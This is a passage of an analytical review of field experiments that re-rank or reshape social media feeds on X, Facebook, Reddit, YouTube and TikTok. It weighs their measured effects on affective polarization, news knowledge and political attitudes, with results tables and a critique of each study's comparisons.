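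Some platforms now let researchers change more than the browser page. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) recommend experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services for real users. Facebook and X keep those parts of their systems closed. But most people still use the older platforms, and studying those feeds still requires an extension or the company's help.

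### Hostile posts on X

The X experiment tested a specific kind of content, which the team called "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity", or AAPA. The language model checked each political post for eight features:

- dislike of supporters of the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
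- distrust of people in general
- resistance to contact with supporters of the other party
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A post with at least four of these features counted as AAPA. The method came from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which tested it in online experiments with fixed feeds. Piccardi and colleagues report that the model's scores agreed well with human judgements in that work, and that ranking feeds by those scores reduced partisan hostility.

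The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans from two survey panels in July and August 2024. To qualify, people needed an algorithmic feed with at least 5% political or social content, a requirement that excluded about a quarter of those screened. According to Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, the study period included the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race.

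The 1,256 people who completed the study took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One experiment reduced exposure to AAPA posts (727 people) and the other increased it (529 people). Both lasted ten days. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three days as a baseline, and the treatment ran for the remaining seven.

During the baseline period, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and AAPA posts made up about 10.6% of their feeds, or roughly 17 a day. The first treatment cut exposure to these posts by 91% compared with the control group, or about 15 fewer a day based on those averages. The second raised exposure by 23%, or about four more a day. The server chose the extra posts at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts in the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

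Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a feeling thermometer, both in the feed and in a survey the day after the experiment. In the feed, they also rated their anger and sadness from 0 to 100. The table gives differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer AAPA posts | More AAPA posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
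| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

These figures come from the November 2024 preprint. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Its abstract reports the same number of participants and a shift of two points in either direction.

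The two effects measured after the experiment are each barely statistically significant, but together they are more convincing. If AAPA posts had no effect, each experiment would have had about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, and the chance of both would be 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

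Surprisingly, adding four posts a day had about as much effect as removing 15. The added posts may have been more powerful because they were drawn from the most extreme ones available. The similarity could also be due to chance, since the intervals are wide enough for one true effect to be several times the other. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of the effect's direction than of how it grows with the number of posts.

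There is little sign that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. A statistical model did no better than chance at predicting from these replies whether someone was in the treatment or control group.

Anger and sadness changed when participants were asked about them in the feed, but calm and excitement did not, and the survey after the experiment found no significant change in any of the four. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. Differences between the questions may also partly explain the results. In the feed, participants rated how they felt at that moment, and in the control group of the first experiment the question appeared directly after an AAPA post. The later survey asked how often they had felt each emotion while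 reading social media over the past week, with only five possible answers. Those answers could easily miss a brief reaction to a few posts.

The researchers also asked about seven related attitudes, including support for partisan violence and for undemocratic practices. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant change in any of them. People felt slightly warmer or colder towards the other party, but there is no good evidence that they became more or less committed to democracy.

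### Five new ranking rules

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge looked for ranking rules that would promote constructive content. The organisers chose two rules themselves and held a competition among researchers for the other three. They assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rules or to a control group with the platforms' normal ranking.

- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by how constructive they were. Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, a tool that scores text, rated each one for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the rule averaged the six ratings.
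- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same average but subtracted points for toxic language, such as insults and threats, and for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political 20% of posts with ones that contradict ideas about what each party believes. The instructions for its language model gave the example of a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for African Americans.
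- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the topics in each person's feed. Half the weight in its selection went to moderate outlets, and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. The added posts made up no more than 15% of what a person saw in a day.

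The first two rules only changed the order of what the platform had sent. The second used this formula:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a well-argued post that insults its opponents scores 0.6 for constructive qualities, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.6 for toxicity. Its total is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. A dull but polite post with scores of 0.3, 0 and 0 would total 0.3, so it would rank above the insulting post under this rule but below it under *Uprank Bridging*.

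The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants answered the surveys before they had used the new rankings for that long. The two rules based on Perspective started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. The final survey ran from 10 to 20 January, about four months after the first two rules started and three months after the others. An earlier survey, which drew more responses, came just before the election, less than two months after the first rules started.

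### Small gains and mixed costs

The team measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rules, the index fell by 0.027 SD. The table shows the results by rule, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors. Asterisks in the other columns mark effects significant at the 5% level.

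| Rule | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
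| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarization point in the same direction, but only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had individually significant effects. The intervals overlap too much to show which rule works best. It is also unclear what improved. The gap between the two thermometer ratings narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but the interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. Participants seemed to feel a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant on its own. The evidence for an effect therefore depends on the combined index, one of ten main outcomes the team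 registered in advance.

The team found no significant effects on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The interval for support for partisan violence ran from −0.02 to 0.06 SD, so a substantial reduction is unlikely. *Add News* was meant to improve news knowledge, but it had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Trust in people in general, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

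The index of user experience was based on questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. It fell most under *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. *Add News* reduced polarization but made the platforms less pleasant to use. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had about the same effect on polarization and did not detectably worsen user experience.

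Time spent rose on X but fell on Facebook and Reddit. The pooled figures for time may not represent all five rules, because they are almost identical to the separate estimates for the two Perspective rules combined. A simple average of the five rules gives an increase on X of about 0.13 minutes a day, less than half the pooled figure of 0.32. The staggered start is a likely reason, because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are equally far into their intervention period, and few people in the control group were on the same schedule as those assigned to the three later rules. The results for each rule are a better guide, and they show that *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X while other rules increased it.

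The effect on polarization may have been small partly because participants had little exposure to the re-ranked feeds. They spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers, compared with 44 minutes on X alone in the earlier experiment. When the team excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the treatment, the estimate shrank to −0.015 SD and was no longer significant. This could mean that the new rankings mattered most on X, but the estimate from the smaller sample is too imprecise to establish a difference.

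### What re-ranking identifies

A re-ranking experiment estimates the effect of replacing the platform's ranking with a rule chosen by researchers. In the first X experiment, participants saw fewer AAPA posts and more of the posts that moved up to replace them. The result depends on both changes, so replacing AAPA posts with calm political arguments might have had a different effect from replacing them with holiday photos. Piccardi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record what participants saw instead.

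The experiment did not measure the effect of X's own algorithm. To estimate that effect from the results, researchers would need to know how many more AAPA posts the algorithm shows than an alternative such as a chronological feed, and how else the two feeds differ. The experiment supports the conclusion that an algorithm can affect partisan feelings if it shows people many more or many fewer hostile posts. Scientific American goes further and presents the study as compelling evidence that platforms' algorithms cause polarization.

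Other research suggests that engagement-based ranking promotes such posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards the other side, and readers said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, by 0.17 SD. Yet switching between X's two feeds did not detectably change affective polarization in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

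These findings are compatible because switching feeds changes the amount of political content only slightly and alters many other things at once, whereas moving down nearly all AAPA posts is a much larger and more targeted change. Ranking by engagement may also promote political posts in general more than it promotes hostility. In the X re-ranking experiment, participants liked 4.6% of the AAPA posts they saw, 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of non-political ones.

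The same reasoning helps explain why the Meta experiments found no effect. In the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025), Saveski points out that earlier studies changed whole categories of sources or the type of feed, while re-ranking targets the posts most likely to polarize. But the results may not conflict, because the Meta experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.027 SD. If warmth towards the other party has an SD of about 25 degrees, the 2.11-degree effect on X is about 0.08 SD, which is also too small for that Meta experiment to rule out.

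The meaning of the result depends on how well the researchers defined the content they moved. The University of Washington gives calls for violence or for jailing the other party's supporters as examples of AAPA content, but the most common features were resistance to contact with the other side, biased evaluation of facts and dislike of opponents. The model's instructions for biased evaluation included posts that discuss a controversial issue from a particular political stance, as a lot of ordinary argument does. About a third of all political posts in participants' feeds counted as AAPA. The treatment probably removed a good deal of one-sided but unremarkable commentary as well as extreme posts, and the experiment cannot show which of these made people colder towards the other party.

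The definitions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had similar problems. The team dropped a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly detected long comments, and it did not systematically validate the model that predicted what both parties would approve of. *Diverse Approval* could therefore have had a weak result because the idea was poor or because the model predicted approval inaccurately.

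### The comparison with years of polarization

Both teams express their results as years of rising polarization in the United States. Piccardi and colleagues equate their two effects after the experiment with 3 and 3.6 years of change. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compares its 1.5-degree effect with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year over four decades:

1.5 degrees ÷ 0.6 degrees a year = 2.5 years

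The 1.5-degree fall does equal two and a half years of rising polarization, but that sounds large mainly because polarization has risen slowly. Participants' ratings of the two parties were about 40 degrees apart on average, so the fall closed less than 4% of the gap. Participants also differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 35 degrees, which makes the fall 0.04 standard deviations.

Expressing an effect as a single number of years also leaves out the uncertainty. Piccardi and colleagues' comparison implies a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year. At that rate, the interval for fewer AAPA posts runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 years, and the interval for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge runs from about five years of reversal to a slight increase.

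The two experiments measured different outcomes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. The public data files show that the X experiment asked about both parties beforehand but only about the opposing party afterwards. If participants also became warmer towards their own party, the gap would have narrowed by less than 2.11 degrees. The similarity between 2.11 and 1.5 degrees is therefore weaker evidence of replication than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests.

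The comparison is also difficult because the national trend has lasted and accumulated over decades, whereas the X team took its final measurement one day after a week of treatment. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, repeats the comparison with three years but adds that nobody knows whether the effect persists. A thermometer rating that rises two degrees after a quiet week online may fall again after a hostile one. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the national trend social media caused.

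The Prosocial Ranking Challenge cites a review in which other interventions reduced polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, more than three times the effect estimated in its own trial. Most of those interventions were single sessions, which may have effects that fade and are hard to repeat for millions of people. A platform could apply a new ranking rule to all its users and keep it running. The researchers expect this to have a larger effect than their trial did, partly because users influence one another, but they can't test that with an experiment that changes feeds one browser at a time.

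## Steering people towards political or apolitical accounts

A re-ranking extension changes a platform's ranking after the platform has produced it. Researchers can instead change the data the platform uses to produce the ranking, by paying people to follow new accounts or by adding videos to their viewing history. The platform's algorithm still determines how much related content they see.

Most of these studies use encouragement designs, in which researchers randomly assign an invitation or payment and participants choose whether to consume the content. Researchers can run these studies without the company's help, and a new follow changes the feed on a person's phone as well as on their computer. However, people can decline the invitation or scroll past the new posts. Following new accounts may also lead them to spend more time on the platform, where they see other content too. In an experiment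 during the 2024 US election, this extra time on the platform may have shifted the political attitudes of people paid to follow comedians, cooks and other non-political accounts.

### Opposing views on Twitter and Facebook

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing opposing political views makes people more moderate. In October 2017, they surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing side, but the researchers did not tell participants this in advance. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages.

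About 65% of the Democrats invited to follow the conservative bot did so, as did about 57% of the Republicans invited to follow the liberal bot. A month later, the invited Republicans held more conservative policy positions than the Republican control group, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.11 SD. The invited Democrats were 0.02 points more liberal than their control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

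The estimate for Republicans rises to 0.19 points for those who followed the bot all month, and to 0.60 points for the 53 who answered every weekly question correctly. The researchers got these larger figures by attributing the same 0.12-point difference to smaller and smaller groups of compliers, so the increase isn't evidence that more exposure caused a stronger backlash. The figure of 0.60 is right only if the bot had no effect on anyone who paid less attention. The two parties' estimates of backlash differ by 0.10 points, but that difference is also uncertain. The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval from about zero to 0.20.

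Bail and colleagues could not tell what caused the backlash. Their bot showed people more opposing views, but it also showed them more political content overall, and it retweeted prominent figures, who are more polarized than most voters. A third group following an apolitical bot would have shown whether the extra tweets and weekly questions had effects of their own, but separating the effect of opposing views from that of political content in general would have required a bot that retweeted the participant's own side.

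Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran a much larger experiment on Facebook with both liberal and conservative news outlets. More than 30,000 people took a survey in early 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021). Near the end, the survey offered a third of them the chance to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as the *New York Times* and MSNBC. It offered another third conservative outlets, such as the *Wall Street Journal* and Fox News, and the rest received no offer. Nearly 2,000 people also installed an extension that recorded their Facebook feeds and the news sites they visited.

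The subscriptions changed what people read outside Facebook. A post on the forum LessWrong, *does diverse news decrease polarization*, gives the figures from the paper. Offering people opposing outlets increased visits to those outlets' websites by 79%, from 1.70 to about 3.04 in two weeks, which is less than one extra visit a week. Offering like-minded outlets increased visits to their websites by 21%, from 13.23 to about 15.95.

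Levy found that news from opposing outlets made people less negative about the other party, but found no evidence that opposing or like-minded outlets changed political opinions. The effect on feelings was small. Levy reports in slides from 2020 that offering people opposing outlets rather than like-minded ones lowered affective polarization by 0.58 degrees on the feeling thermometer, or by 0.96 degrees among those who took up the offer.

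Facebook's algorithm also weakened the treatment. People saw fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, partly because they subscribed to fewer opposing outlets and used Facebook less after subscribing to them. But even when people had subscribed to an opposing outlet, the algorithm was less likely to show them its posts than those of a like-minded outlet.

### Why the two experiments disagree

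The results conflict less than they appear to, because the backlash on Twitter was in policy positions, while the improvement on Facebook was in feelings towards the other party. According to the AEA, Levy suggested that participants came to understand the other side's arguments better, which people can do while still disagreeing with them.

Republicans' policy positions moved to the right in the Twitter experiment, but Levy found no change in policy positions on Facebook. The content may explain the difference. The Twitter bot delivered 24 messages a day, many from politicians and campaigners, and participants earned money for remembering what they contained. Levy offered subscriptions to news organisations, and people could read or ignore whatever Facebook then showed them. A senator's attack on one's own party may provoke more resistance than a news report with a liberal slant.

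Chance could also account for much of the difference. The result for Republicans on Twitter comes from 542 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.21 points, so the true backlash could be very small. About 17,600 people completed Levy's later survey, which makes that experiment the better guide to the effects of subscribing to ordinary news outlets, but it provides less information about the effects of receiving a stream of messages from the other party's politicians.

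### Training YouTube to recommend news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed a recommender's data about people without asking them to follow or watch anything. They first tried the method on 8,600 automated accounts, which replayed the viewing histories of 215 real people and then played extra news videos. Adding news videos equal to 10% of an account's history multiplied the share of news in its recommendations by about 1.9, and adding 50% multiplied it by about 3.6.

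The researchers then recruited 2,142 American adults who often used YouTube and asked them to install a browser extension for four weeks between November 2022 and January 2023. For one group, the extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes while the browser was open, and YouTube recorded these videos in the person's history. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section. The control group saw no changes. The first week provided a baseline, the treatments ran for the next two weeks, and the extension kept recording for one more week.

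The background videos changed both recommendations and viewing:

| Group with background news videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

During weeks 2 and 3, news made up 7.7% of the control group's recommendations and 3.6% of the videos they watched. People whose history included the background videos, which made news easier to find, watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. The banner telling people that news was good for them had no detectable effect, and only 12.7% of those who saw it clicked on the link.

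Recommendations also became less one-sided. On a scale where negative scores lean left and positive scores lean right, the average slant of YouTube's recommendations fell from 0.35 to 0.24 for very conservative users and moved from −0.13 to −0.02 for very liberal users. People still picked videos that matched their views. The videos very conservative users watched had an average slant of 0.59 before the treatment and 0.46 afterwards, well to the right of their recommendations both times.

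Yu and colleagues report no effects on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. But they tested this by comparing the attitudes of people who watched more news with those of people who watched less, holding the assigned group constant, rather than by comparing the average attitudes of the randomly assigned groups. Within a group, how much news people watch depends largely on their own interests, so the test reintroduces self-selection. Adjusting for earlier attitudes, as the researchers did for most outcomes, only partly solves this problem.

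Even a comparison of the assigned groups might have shown no effect on attitudes. One extra video per active day is at most 14 over two weeks, and the background videos were politically balanced, so there was little reason to expect attitudes to shift in either direction. The experiment provides good evidence that a person's viewing history affects what YouTube recommends, but much weaker evidence about persuasion.

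### Paying people to follow creators

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a stronger and longer treatment, with content that clearly leaned in one political direction. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Participants completed surveys in August 2024, in late October just before the presidential election, and in January 2025. In the sample, 46% identified with or leaned towards the Democrats and 26% the Republicans.

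The researchers encouraged most participants to follow five creators, people who had built an audience by posting their own videos online. They randomly assigned each of these participants to one of three arms, and each arm had its own pool of 20 creators:

- *Political* creators covered news and current affairs from a progressive and often partisan viewpoint. A language model classified 77% of their videos during the experiment as political.
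- *Mostly apolitical* creators usually posted about subjects such as food, fashion and entertainment. They were also fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid each of them to make about ten videos on climate change, democracy, the economy or public health. These videos had a liberal message but did not support a party. About 20% of the creators' videos were political.
- *Non-political* creators posted comedy, travel, animals and similar material. About 10% of their videos touched on politics, with no lean to either side. This was the placebo arm, which went through the same procedure with apolitical content.

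A control group received no recommendations. Every two weeks, another group received a text message and email summarising the Initiative's themes. Managers of the Initiative were among the authors and helped design the study and interpret the results, but only the academic authors handled the data.

The researchers used their own algorithm to choose five creators from the assigned pool for each participant, based on the person's interests and preferred platforms. They had trained it on the reactions of 278 people in a pilot study. The experiment therefore measures the effect of encouraging people to follow creators matched to them. It does not show which creators TikTok or YouTube would have recommended, or how those recommendations would have affected them.

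Within each arm, the researchers also randomised the incentive. Some participants received only the recommendations. Others could earn $1 for each creator they followed, with a screenshot as proof. The rest could take nine fortnightly quizzes and earn $20 each time they correctly answered at least four of five questions about their creators. The questions covered non-political details so that the quizzes would not teach people about politics. The researchers entered participants without quizzes into lotteries for completing the later surveys, to limit differences in dropout.

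Before anyone dropped out, the study assigned one in 13 of its 4,716 participants (about 363 people) to each of the nine combinations of creator and incentive, and two in 13 (about 725) to each of the control and text-message groups. The main results come only from the three quiz groups, or about 1,090 people, because the quizzes increased viewing far more than the other incentives.

### How much people watched

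People in the quiz groups reported watching about 11 to 15 videos from each assigned creator by January. The control group reported watching 2.5 from each creator they might have been assigned. The YouTube viewing histories that 1,149 participants shared support this, showing six to eight videos per creator on that platform alone. On survey questions about the creators' content that offered no reward, people in the quiz groups were about 40 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than the control group, which answered correctly 8% of the time.

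Without quizzes, the increase in reported viewing was only about 30% as large. Viewing was 9.5 times higher in weeks when a quiz was open, so some people were probably watching just to earn the $20. Chmel and colleagues argue that their estimates may be a lower bound, because people feel closer to creators they have chosen. The estimates could also be too high, since someone preparing for a quiz may pay more attention than someone scrolling through a feed.

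By January, people in the quiz groups who were assigned mostly apolitical or non-political creators reported spending about 13% more total time on the three platforms than the control group. Those assigned political creators reported 6% more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Apart from the assigned creators' videos, the political mix of what people watched on YouTube did not change detectably.

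### Effects before the election and in January

The table compares each quiz group with the control group. The first two rows and the last two are in percentage points, and the others are in standard deviations. Asterisks mark estimates whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Outcome | Political creators | Mostly apolitical creators | Non-political creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about political news, October | +18.8* | +9.8* | +4.6 |
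| Correct answers about political news, January | +14.2* | +7.4* | +5.5* |
| Liberal policy positions, October | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Liberal policy positions, January | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Favourable view of Democrats, October | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.08* |
| Favourable view of Democrats, January | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Favourable view of Republicans, October | −0.07* | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Favourable view of Republicans, January | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
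| Gave to a liberal cause, January | +8.5* | +12.7* | +5.6 |
| Reported voting for Kamala Harris, January | +2.9 | −1.6 | −3.6 |

The clearest effect was on knowledge. In October, the control group answered 43% of the questions correctly, while people with political creators answered about 62% correctly. The questions covered current political news, such as which state Tim Walz governed, rather than the themes of the Initiative's videos. Even the non-political group learned a little, perhaps because it spent more time online.

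The other strong result was in donations. Participants divided $100 of the researchers' money among up to two of ten organisations. Four supported progressive causes, four supported conservative causes and two were non-political. The researchers paid out 50 randomly chosen allocations. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one progressive organisation, compared with about 74% of people assigned mostly apolitical creators and 70% of those assigned political creators. Giving to conservative causes hardly changed.

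In the same January survey, however, neither group's policy positions differed detectably from the control group's. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the donation task detected lasting changes that the more complicated attitude scales missed. After months of quizzes about progressive creators, participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and they were not giving their own money. Some of the increase may not have come from progressive content, because giving to liberal causes also rose by 5.6 points in the non-political group, although that rise could be due to chance.

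The results on party preferences are less certain. People with political creators were about six points more likely than those with non-political creators to report having voted for Harris, but only about three points more likely than the control group. Chmel and colleagues are cautious about this result because participants' reported votes for the House and Senate showed no similar shift towards the Democrats. They found no effect on turnout.

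The researchers also corrected for making 94 comparisons. The effects on knowledge and donations remained clear, but the results on policy and party attitudes became much less certain. Up to 30% of findings as weak as the weakest of these attitude results could be false positives.

### What each comparison measures

Chmel and colleagues combined policy positions, political outlook, views of the parties, vote choice and donations into one index. They had not planned this index in advance, but it is more precise than the separate measures. The table shows effects in standard deviations, and positive figures are liberal shifts. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

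| Comparison | October | January |
|---|---|---|
| Political creators − control | 0.080 (0.011 to 0.149) | 0.099 (0.015 to 0.183) |
| Mostly apolitical creators − control | 0.040 (−0.034 to 0.114) | 0.080 (−0.006 to 0.166) |
| Non-political creators − control | −0.071 (−0.138 to −0.004) | −0.008 (−0.092 to 0.076) |
| Political − non-political creators | 0.150 (0.076 to 0.224) | 0.107 (0.009 to 0.205) |
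| Mostly apolitical − non-political creators | 0.110 (0.030 to 0.190) | 0.088 (−0.012 to 0.188) |

Comparing political with non-political creators is meant to isolate the effect of political content. Both groups had quizzes, payments and five new creators to follow, and both had a reason to spend more time online. Comparing non-political creators with the control group is meant to capture the effect of that extra time. The two comparisons are linked:

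political − non-political = (political − control) − (non-political − control)

For October, this gives 0.080 − (−0.071) = 0.151, which matches the reported 0.150 apart from rounding. Nearly half of the difference between the political and non-political groups therefore came from the non-political group moving right. In January, the same calculation gives 0.099 − (−0.008) = 0.107, so almost all of the difference came from the political group.

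The choice of baseline matters most for policy views, because the evidence that creators shifted them before the election depends heavily on comparing against the placebo arm (people with non-political creators). In October, people with political creators were 0.12 SD more liberal on policy than the placebo arm, and people with mostly apolitical creators were 0.15 SD more liberal. Compared with the control group, they were only 0.03 and 0.05 SD more liberal, and neither difference was statistically significant.

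Neither comparison fully isolates its intended effect. Time on social media may have risen less with political creators than with non-political ones. The creators also differed in more than their politics, with men making up 65% of the non-political pool, 35% of the political pool and 15% of the mostly apolitical pool. The comparison between non-political creators and the control group includes the effects of the quizzes, payments and creators' videos, as well as extra time on the platform. People in the quiz groups also watched less television.

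Which groups to compare depends on the question. A campaign deciding whether to fund political or non-political videos for people who will be online anyway should compare the political group with the non-political group. Someone who wants to know how encouraging people to follow political creators changes their attitudes overall should compare the political group with the control group, because any extra time online is part of that effect.

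### Why the non-political group moved right

Non-political creators used as a placebo may have no political effect themselves, but people who open TikTok to watch them also see whatever else the app recommends. If the rest of the feed affects political attitudes, a placebo that increases use of the app will change those attitudes too.

Chmel and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the shift. Their participants leaned left, but the rest of what they watched on YouTube was about evenly balanced between left and right, so extra time online may have exposed them to views to the right of their own. Conservative content may also have been more persuasive than liberal content during the campaign, even in equal amounts.

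A rough calculation shows how much extra political content this might involve. The control group reported an average of 20 hours a week on the three platforms before the election, and the quiz groups' use rose by about 10%. In the YouTube histories, 7.4% of the videos that the control group watched were political. If that share applied to time on all three platforms, the extra exposure would be:

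20 hours × 0.10 × 0.074 ≈ 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes a week

This is not much extra exposure, especially as the content was balanced overall. It could be an underestimate, because participants thought about half of what they saw on social media was political, which would put the extra exposure at about an hour a week.

Other evidence gives the explanation mixed support. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that adding an algorithmic feed can move people to the right. But in the Meta experiment on like-minded sources, three months of a more mixed feed did not detectably change people's attitudes, which makes it less likely that balanced content alone would do so. The viewing histories do not show that the non-political group watched more videos in total, although the people who shared them also reported a smaller increase in use. In January, the non-political group still reported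 spending extra time online, but its policy positions were no longer to the right of the control group's. This fits the explanation only if the content became less conservative or less persuasive after the election.

Watching less television could have contributed to the shift if the programmes people gave up had been keeping their views more liberal. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the upper end of the October interval, −0.004, is barely below zero and the researchers had not predicted a conservative shift. If the non-political group was unusually conservative in October, this would exaggerate the effects of both political and mostly apolitical creators, because both are measured against that group.

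Splitting the non-political group by party would help test the explanation. If balanced content pulls people towards the centre, liberals should move right and conservatives should move left. If conservative content was more persuasive, both should move right. The existing experiment started with about 363 people in this group, which is probably too few to distinguish these patterns reliably.

The shift could therefore plausibly be an effect of extra time online, but the evidence for it is weak. It still shows why an experiment like this needs both a placebo arm and an untreated control group. Chmel and colleagues would have estimated the October effect of political creators at 0.150 SD if they had only the placebo arm for comparison, and at 0.080 SD if they had only the control group.

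### Trust and the amount of politics

Mostly apolitical creators produced about a quarter as much political content as political creators, yet participants steered towards either group held similar policy positions. Chmel and colleagues conclude that the mostly apolitical creators were more persuasive per political video, and suggest that trust is the reason. Participants steered towards these creators rated them as more informative and trustworthy than participants in the other arms rated theirs. The effects also appeared strongest among people who felt connected to their creators. But the researchers did not randomise how connected people felt, and people may trust a creator more because they already find the message convincing.

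The per-video estimates are also fragile because they use the non-political group as the baseline. Out of 60 videos, about 12 would be political in the mostly apolitical arm and 46 in the political arm. Dividing each arm's October policy difference from the non-political group by its number of political videos gives about 0.013 SD per political video for mostly apolitical creators and 0.003 for political ones. If the non-political group's shift was due to chance, both arms would appear to have an effect even if their videos had persuaded no one. When the arms are compared with the control group instead, both policy effects are too uncertain for their ratio to mean much.

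The text messages covered the same themes as the Initiative's videos, so comparisons with the text-message group also test whether the messenger matters. In January, people with mostly apolitical creators scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-message group on an index of giving to liberal over conservative causes. The two groups' policy positions did not differ detectably in either survey. Creators may be better messengers in some respects, but the evidence comes mainly from the donation task. The experiment had no arm with conservative creators, so it did not test whether they would have similar effects in the other direction.

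In *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026) report a field experiment with young adults at a large American public university. Watching political content on TikTok increased negative emotions, as hostile posts did in the X re-ranking experiment, but had no apparent effect on political attitudes. The experiment lasted a month, according to Chmel and colleagues, whose own ran for more than four months around a presidential election. The longer treatment might explain why Chmel and colleagues found some movement in attitudes, but they also used different creators, participants and incentives.

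## Separating the recommendation from the user's choice

In the experiments with paid follows and background videos, participants decided how much to watch. Researchers can remove this self-selection by making everyone watch a particular video, but many participants will then see something they would never have opened at home. Letting people choose is more realistic, but researchers can't analyse viewing as if they had assigned it, because it is now an outcome of the experiment.

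### Forced viewing and free choice

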